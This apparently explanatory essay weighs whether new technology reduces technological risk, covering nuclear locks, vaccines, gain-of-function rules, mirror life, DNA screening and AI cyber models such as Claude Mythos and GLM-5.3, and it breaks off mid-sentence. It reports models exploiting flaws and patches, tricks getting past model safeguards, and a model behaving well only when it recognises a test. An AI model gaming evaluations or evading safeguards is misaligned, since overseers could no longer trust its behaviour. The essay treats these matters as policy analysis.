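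Detection also does not stop a programme by itself. North Korea would count as a success for detection in the model, because inspectors discovered its violations in the early 1990s, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

### Did technology, deterrence, treaties or luck keep the peace?

Weapon locks and missile submarines reduced the ongoing risk from existing arsenals without taking away a rival's ability to retaliate. A country can therefore be safer if its rival copies them. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the American locks, called permissive action links (PALs), in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. But if a rival copies a missile shield, each side has more reason to fear that the other will strike first.

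But these inventions can't explain the whole period without nuclear war, which began fifteen years before the first missile submarine and the first successful spy satellite. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, is an alternative explanation, and some theorists claim that more nuclear states would make the world more peaceful. Submarines strengthen deterrence, though, because retaliation only deters an attacker who expects the other side's weapons to survive. Deterrence also doesn't stop a bomb from exploding in a plane crash, so the devices that prevent accidents deserve separate credit.

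The effects of treaties and technology are also hard to separate, but the history of the test ban provides some evidence. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. The rivalry was the same for every kind of test, but they agreed only to bans they could verify. By contrast, the end of the Cold War explains most of the fall in the world's stockpile, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. No new countermeasure explains it, though satellites and inspectors made it possible to check the reductions. Generous and colleagues likewise credit a combination of deterrence, arms control and physical defences, rather than any one invention.

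Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out. After eighty-one years without nuclear war, we can exclude only an average risk above about 3.6% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. We also can't tell from the record whether the risk fell after 1960, because there was no nuclear war in the preceding fifteen years either. The case for locks and submarines therefore rests on how they work, and neither would have corrected the false report on Petrov's screen in 1983.

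## Has research on defences against disease made pandemics less likely?

Defences against disease are easier to judge than defences against nuclear war, because people use them every day. Their greatest success was ending smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

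Edward Jenner introduced the essential invention, the first smallpox vaccine, in 1796, which was 171 years before that campaign began. Newer inventions helped, especially a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that used less vaccine per person. Health workers also stopped trying to vaccinate everyone and instead searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This worked partly because smallpox causes an obvious rash and infects only humans. Influenza viruses and coronaviruses also live in animals, so vaccinating people cannot eradicate them.

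Eradicating smallpox also created a new weakness, because countries stopped vaccinating and most people alive today have no immunity. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said the programme produced it in large quantities as a weapon.

Vaccines have also greatly reduced deaths from diseases that still circulate. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* combines 21 models of diseases such as measles, hepatitis B and yellow fever. It estimates that vaccinations given between 2000 and 2019 prevented 50 million deaths, some of which would have come decades later. This is strong evidence for the benefits of medical research, but it concerns familiar diseases that already had vaccines.

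### A vaccine designed in days

Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of a vaccine. They could work so fast because other scientists had spent years on RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses. Trials, manufacturing and approval took far longer. The first person to receive a Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial got it on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published, so an instant design would have saved only two of those days.

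Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many lives the vaccines saved in that year. They fitted a model of the epidemic to reported deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines, which resulted in 14.4 million more deaths. When they used excess deaths instead, meaning all deaths above the normal number, the estimate rose to 19.8 million.

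These figures depend on assumptions about a world without vaccines, which nobody could observe. The model does not account for people and governments taking more precautions as deaths rose, so its estimate is probably too high. John Ioannidis and colleagues, who assumed that infection was less deadly, estimated that vaccines saved about 2.5 million lives over the whole period from 2020 to 2024, which would still be a large gain.

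Delivery was even slower in poor countries. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. WHO had wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by then, and Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting that target would have saved about 600,000 more lives.

The Covid-19 vaccines made the pandemic less deadly, but they did not make it less likely, because the virus had spread around the world before anyone could use them. A disease that could threaten civilisation, such as one that spread as fast as Covid-19 but killed most of the people it infected, would have done much of its damage before vaccination campaigns began in December 2020.

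### Harm from protective work

Work on defences has sometimes caused the diseases it was meant to prevent. In April 1955, soon after the United States approved Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, some newly vaccinated children became paralysed. The cause is certain, because investigators found live virus in batches sold by Cutter Laboratories, a Californian manufacturer. Those batches caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, left 164 people permanently paralysed and killed ten, including relatives and other contacts of the vaccinated children. The government suspended vaccination, tightened its safety tests and then resumed the programme. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957, so the programme prevented far more harm than it caused.

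In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked above a laboratory that studied smallpox and related viruses, partly to find out whether an animal virus could bring the disease back after eradication. She died that September and is the last person known to have died of smallpox. An official inquiry traced the virus to the laboratory, and few experts doubt this, but it is much less certain how the virus reached her. In 1979 a court cleared the university of breaking safety law.

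The influenza of 1977 did far more damage. By a rough but widely repeated estimate, it killed 700,000 people. Its origin is harder to establish. An H1N1 virus spread around the world from northern China and the Soviet Union, twenty years after H1N1 had stopped circulating. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so most virologists think it came from a laboratory freezer. Nobody knows how it got out, though Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial gone wrong was more likely than a laboratory accident.

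In the last case, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in September and October 2001. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academies found that the genetic evidence supported a link to a flask of spores in his care, but that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores in the letters came from. The FBI's conclusion is probably right but unproven.

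After the anthrax attacks, the United States raised its spending on civilian biodefence from about $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. The money paid for vaccines and detectors, but also gave more people access to dangerous germs. If the FBI was right that an insider carried out the attacks, the spending put more people in a position to do the same. Sagan identified this problem with extra guards at nuclear sites.

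Vaccines have saved many times more lives than were lost in these four events. That would be much less clear if Covid-19 had come from a research accident, which is still disputed. Countries have reported about seven million deaths from the disease. Watson and colleagues estimate, also using reported deaths, that Covid-19 vaccines prevented roughly twice that many in their first year.

### The gain-of-function dispute

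Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it becomes better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to develop vaccines and other countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The public dispute began in 2011 over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year to allow a debate, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Fauci, Nabel and Collins defended the experiments.

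Critics doubt that the benefits are large. Health officials sample only a tiny fraction of the viruses in animals, so they may never see the mutations they have learned to look for. The same mutation can also have different effects in different strains. The 2009 influenza pandemic began in pigs, and nobody noticed the virus until it was spreading among people.

The critics' main argument is that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated in 2014 that a laboratory with strong safety measures has about a 0.2% chance per year of an infection among its staff. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have an 18% chance of at least one infection. Most such infections would not spread, but Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this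 by the number of people such a virus might kill and got an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that these figures ignored the special precautions in his laboratory and the properties of the strains he used. He put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The two estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. The critics based theirs on infections in many kinds of laboratory, some with weaker precautions. Fouchier multiplied the success rates of several safeguards, which is reliable only if they fail independently.

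There have been four influenza pandemics since 1918 (leaving out 1977), so the chance of one is roughly 4% a year. On the critics' figures, ten laboratories would add between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to that chance. If an accidental pandemic were as deadly as a natural one, the research would have to reduce the expected deaths from natural pandemics by between 2.5% and 25% to offset the added risk. On Fouchier's figure, almost any benefit would be enough.

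Nobody has measured that benefit. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed gain-of-function research for NIH, calculated the risks in detail but mostly described the benefits in words. To argue that the research is a cure for the risks it creates, defenders would also have to show that safer work, such as research on broadly protective vaccines, could not provide the same protection in time.

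### American rules from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when case-by-case reviews took its place. A federal advisory board began discussing stricter rules in January 2020, but put this work aside to concentrate on the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023) of the *New York Times*.

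In May 2024 the Biden administration announced rules that would require special reviews for more experiments. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch, a leading critic of the old system, gave the rules an A minus. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a group of experts called them the clearest in the world for this kind of research but complained that they covered only government-funded work.

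These rules never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and a halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. If it is unclear whether the ban covers an experiment, an independent board will review the proposal, normally within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five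 years.

The policy does not ban privately funded work, though universities that receive federal money must report it. It permits purely computational research in most cases, including the design of new biological agents. It also says it does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures. But researchers often need to know whether a germ can become resistant to a new drug, and some of that work could fall within the ban. The policy says the benefits of such research "should be weighed" against the harm, but not how much benefit is enough.

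Scientists disagree about what the rules will do. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive. Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

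The earlier suspensions give some support to these worries. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu, although the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires these projects to wait until the agency publishes its detailed rules. The deadline was 17 November, but about a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the rules as pending.

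### Mirror life

The dangerous work that the July policy bans includes creating mirror organisms. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms of both. Nobody has made one, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to within ten to thirty years.

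In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Some had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project. The group had concluded that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, it might spread through soil, water, plants and animals.

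The group also considered countermeasures and judged them inadequate. Doctors could perhaps treat people with new antibiotics, but nobody could treat the world's wild plants and animals, however many drugs were produced.

The warning is still an inference from what scientists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly to survive outside a laboratory. The most direct way to find out would be to make one, but if the experiment proved the warning right, it could be impossible to undo.

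Later reviews have mostly agreed. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025. That year John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The remaining dispute is mostly about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without any living mirror cell. Some scientists want limits on the research that would bring a mirror cell closer, while others think such limits would block useful work to prevent a distant danger. The American ban applies only to federal funding, and no government had outlawed the research when Huxiu reported on the ban in September 2026.

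Mirror life doesn't fit the argument for faster technology, which assumes that the danger already exists or will come anyway. Making a mirror bacterium would take years of specialised work, and most of the people who could do it no longer want to. Not making one therefore protects people, as well as the wild plants and animals that no drug could save. This protection may weaken, because progress on ordinary synthetic cells could gradually make mirror cells easier to build. Researchers could use the time before then to develop detection methods and treatments, as long as they can do so without making the organism.

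### A repair to DNA screening

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed why DNA companies should check what their customers order. Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the following years (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

Artificial intelligence has made these checks more important. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AI can also design new proteins, which helps medical researchers but created a problem for screening software that looked for known threats.

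Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), tested how well screening software detects dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. They produced the redesigned versions entirely on computers and found that existing software missed thousands of them. They then worked with four companies to develop and install improvements to the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*.

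In a second test, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous designs, GlobalSpec reports. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The update seems to have closed most of a gap of unknown size, and more updates will be needed. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which future artificial proteins will be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

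Even so, this is a good example of technology fixing a weakness that technology exposed. Defenders found the problem before any known attacker used it, and they could study it without creating a dangerous organism. The fix was also software, so a handful of companies could install it without building factories or running clinical trials.

Getting everyone to screen has taken much longer. In 2025, twenty-three years after the poliovirus experiment, the US government first required recipients of its research money to buy DNA from companies that screen. Within weeks, the president ordered a revision of those rules. Under the new version, which NIH explained in November 2026, researchers with federal funding must start buying synthetic DNA from approved suppliers by 13 July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School. The deadline for machines that make DNA in the laboratory is 11 October 2027.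 The earlier requirements stay in force until the change is complete.

These rules do not bind buyers without federal funding. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and would have testers try to deceive the screening systems, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

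## What happened when defenders got the strongest hacking AI first?

The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening worked on a repair before they told the public. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, took the same approach to much of the world's software. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in programs and write *exploits* (working attacks that use those flaws) with little human help. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model but did not put it on general sale. They could use it to check their own code and open-source software, the freely shared code that many other programs rely on.

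Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain Anthropic's reasoning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The company expected other developers to reach the same ability, and wanted defenders to find and repair flaws first, leaving fewer for attackers with comparable models. This approach, called *differential access*, gives defenders a capability earlier or more fully than attackers. It is a form of selective acceleration for dual-use tools, whose owners can favour defence only by choosing who gets them and when.

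The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and about 150 more followed on 2 June. Defenders had a real lead in April. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a British government test in which Mythos Preview attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. It finished in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6.

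### What changed at the firms with access

Most published software flaws receive an identifier called a CVE, so researchers can track them. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from its models. He measured how much each group's disclosures changed from the six months before the launch to the six months after. He also used 26 large non-Chinese firms as a check, but only up to May, because some may have gained access in June.

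Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 flaws a month for a firm that had averaged 29. The increase was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. The Glasswing firms' own security teams were credited with 32 flaws per firm per month, up from about 4.

Repairs did not slow down. Mosk measured how long firms took to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys discoveries from outside researchers. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

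Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large non-Chinese firms. A share can fall just because firms disclose more flaws. If disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,200 and attackers use 14 flaws in both cases, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%, even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk calls the measured decline "suggestive rather than established".

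The result is still mildly encouraging, because Mosk's figures rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, though not a moderate rise or fall. Hundreds of extra disclosures a month could have led to many more attacks, since every disclosure tells attackers about a flaw and many users install patches late.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose its partners, and they differ from Chinese firms in size and in the disclosure laws they face. Mosk's method allows for fixed differences of this kind, but it assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate if the partners had not gained access. Two checks support this assumption. Disclosures in the two groups did not clearly diverge before the partners gained access, and the method found no effect when the launch date was set one year too early.

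The size of the effect is less certain. Relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison covers just two months after the launch, so the effect may not have had time to build up. Firms' own teams also accounted for only a third of the rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Some of them may have been using ordinary AI models, so Mythos may not account for all of the rise.

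Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches, or how many flaws the firms had found and kept private. Six months is also too short to show whether Glasswing prevents attacks, because most of the secret exploits that attackers used in that period probably predated the launch. If defenders are now removing flaws that attackers would have found later, the number of attacks should fall after a delay.

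The benefits may have spread beyond the partners. Independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers kept looking for flaws and moved to code that Mythos had not already searched.

### Few repairs in open-source software

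Anthropic also used Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
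| Patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside review, so some of them may be mistaken.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, reports a much lower number of repairs, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The 629 appeared in news reports later, but both numbers come from the same 2 November update, so the difference does not mean that maintainers fixed another 412 flaws in the meantime.

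The two counts of patched flaws probably differ because of labelling. VulnCheck's tally, cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), lists 4,866 findings as reported and 217 as fixed. These add up to 5,083, almost exactly the number Anthropic says it reported, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably still marked as reported. The higher figure of 629 is the better count of repairs, but it still means that maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

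Of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, 1,654 are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the duplicates don't show that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting, as VulnCheck also suggests. Because duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, the 37,966 candidates probably include many repeats too. The reviewers' 94% success rate doesn't reliably indicate how many of the remaining candidates are valid, because it counts duplicates as valid and reviewers gave priority to the most serious findings.

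VulnCheck is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and finds that attackers have used only two. But Glasswing was meant to find flaws before attackers used them, so the number would also be low if Glasswing had worked. The figure doesn't show whether defenders repaired the other flaws in time or nobody would have exploited them anyway.

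None of these counts covers the repairs that partners made to their own products. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, the flaw does not appear in Anthropic's open-source record, and VulnCheck has no reason to credit Anthropic with it. A company can also repair an online service without publishing anything. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra public disclosures a month. Many of the other flaws may be waiting for repair, or the partners may have fixed them quietly. VulnCheck's figure of 217 is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, although it is a fair warning about open-source software.

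### From finding flaws to fixing them

Human checking fell behind first. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, published on 8 October 2026, Anthropic said it had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". By 2 November it had about 9,000 more candidates and only a few hundred more reviews.

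Anthropic responded in October by launching *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends reports straight from the model to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get the reports sooner, but have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of these reports. He rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. His 24% confirmation rate is far below the 94% that reviewers confirmed, though one project is not a fair sample of all open-source software. Anthropic accepts that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and says the service is for those that can keep up.

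Maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to understand each flaw, then write, test and release a patch. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. By 2 November they had patched 629 of 5,087. The number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the average pace between those dates, roughly 100 patches a month, clearing them would take almost four years. Some of the reports will turn out to be false, which would shorten that time, but thousands of candidates have yet to be reviewed.

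AI can write patches too, but a patch can stop the crash that exposed a flaw without correcting the underlying error, or break something users need. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and successfully patched 43. Anthropic's scanning service suggests fixes, but a person has to approve each one, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's record includes the patches that maintainers release but not the AI-written ones they reject or rewrite, so we can't tell from it how much work faulty patches cause.

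In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web (2026) reports that the credits will fund patching, work to automate it, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs could help most, because maintainers would not have to fix each flaw separately.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, an attacker and a defender each find 50 of a program's 100 flaws, and the attacker is left with 25 it can use. That result assumes the defender patches every flaw it finds. If repairs are slow and the defender patches only 12% of them, roughly the open-source rate so far, it closes six flaws and the attacker can use 47.

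### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

People who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details after a deadline, often 90 days. The deadline gives the maintainer time to write a patch and a reason not to put it off. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, with 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers can get longer if a flaw is hard to fix quickly, for example in critical infrastructure. The limit remains seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and the new deadlines do not apply to unreviewed findings.

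Anthropic's reason is that flaws no longer stay secret as long. The old deadline was based on the assumption that repairs took months of human work and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Now that models can help write patches, and one model often finds the same flaws as another, waiting is more dangerous. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of finding a particular flaw, they have a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. At 1% per day, the chance is 60% within 90 days but 26% within 30 days.

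A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if the patch also arrives sooner. Otherwise, every attacker can learn about a flaw that is still open. Before the launch, even the Glasswing firms, with their large security teams, were fixing only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. Anthropic has left some serious flaws unpublished after its current deadline passed, and is now giving the software's maintainers 30 more days.

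Publishing a patch also carries a risk, because attackers can work out the flaw from the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model analyzed security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to visit a malicious web page. The delay before users receive a fix therefore becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at reading patches, even if maintainers write them promptly.

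### How long was the head start?

GLM-5.3 is also the best guide to when Glasswing's exclusive period ended. It is an *open-weight* model, meaning that its developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained system. People can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, finds that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. For earlier open models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

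The dates support a similar conclusion. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and delayed the weights by two weeks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That was about five months after Glasswing's launch, or nearly six counting the weeks partners had the model before launch. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2%. Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, scored 78%, so defenders with access to it were still ahead.

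Fasano and colleagues write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that simple tricks got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of their tests. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but US government testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Its arrival supports Anthropic's claim that the capability was coming anyway, though Z.ai might have taken longer without American models to learn from and compete with.

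Half a year is probably enough for a large company to repair most of the flaws it knows about, since a typical repair at a Glasswing firm took about 110 days in Mosk's data. Half a year was clearly not enough for the open-source projects, whose backlog would take years to clear at the current pace. Defenders may regain their lead each time a stronger closed model appears, but that model will also find flaws that the last one missed.

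Critics think the restriction did more harm than good. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objects that it kept the best model from most defenders while attackers could freely use open ones. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench, so the claim was premature, but open models had nearly closed the gap two months later.

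Saxe's objection is stronger for the defenders Anthropic left out. Chinese companies make many of the world's routers and cameras, which attackers infect in large numbers and use to attack others. None of those companies could use Mythos. Since August, Anthropic has let some business customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive the results without getting access to the model. This helps more defenders without giving anyone a tool to use on other people's software, but it doesn't help companies that Anthropic won't serve.

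### Moonshot's opposite choice

The Chinese company Moonshot faced the same problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model. It wanted to publish the weights, so it could not choose who would use them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company made the model worse at hacking for everyone by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data and practice exercises. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of cyber capability further.

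*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filtering reduced the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one is still far better at hacking. An attacker can also try more than once, and if each attempt independently had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it released the weights, which it did on 4 November. With the weights public, people can also try to train the missing skills back in.

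Both companies tried to change the order in which attack and defence improve. Anthropic gave defenders the full capability and tried to keep it from attackers for a few months. Moonshot gave both sides the same reduced capability. This also hurts defenders, because a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for checking their own code. The advantage of Moonshot's approach is that nobody has to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and a small company in any country can use the model.

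Filtering would protect people better if every developer of open models did it. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months, so an attacker who found Kimi too limited could download GLM-5.3 instead.

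## Does making AI safe require building more capable AI?

Anthropic could give defenders access to its best hacking model only because it had built one. AI companies similarly argue that protecting people from AI itself requires building more capable AI. A system far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop it. *Alignment* researchers try to prevent this by making AI systems follow human intentions, and many believe they need more capable AI to succeed. If they are right, the claim that more technology is the cure for technological risk holds for AI.

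### Three reasons to keep building

One reason to build more capable AI is that safety researchers need the strongest models to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this idea in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He distrusts predictions about AI that start from theory. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes him as writing that "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat arguments turn out to be wrong. Some problems may also not appear in weak models. For example, a model cannot limit its good behaviour to tests until it can recognise a test.

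Another reason to build more capable AI is that it could do safety research itself. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It hopes such systems will help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. It adds that, despite these hopes, rapid *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs its own successors with little human help, is not a goal worth pursuing in all circumstances.

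The remaining reason is competition. Amodei argues in his essay that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI almost as quickly, and that if democracies stopped, autocracies would carry on. Quartz sums up his thesis as the belief that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, calls the company's participation a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier.

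These reasons support different policies. If researchers need strong models to study, that justifies building them in a laboratory but not selling them. Using AI to automate safety research justifies more capability only if the safety work gets enough of the benefit. The argument from competition implies only that one company's restraint would achieve little, not that stronger AI makes anyone safer.

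### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom, who warned about technology in his vulnerable world hypothesis, has also made the most detailed recent argument for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

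His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

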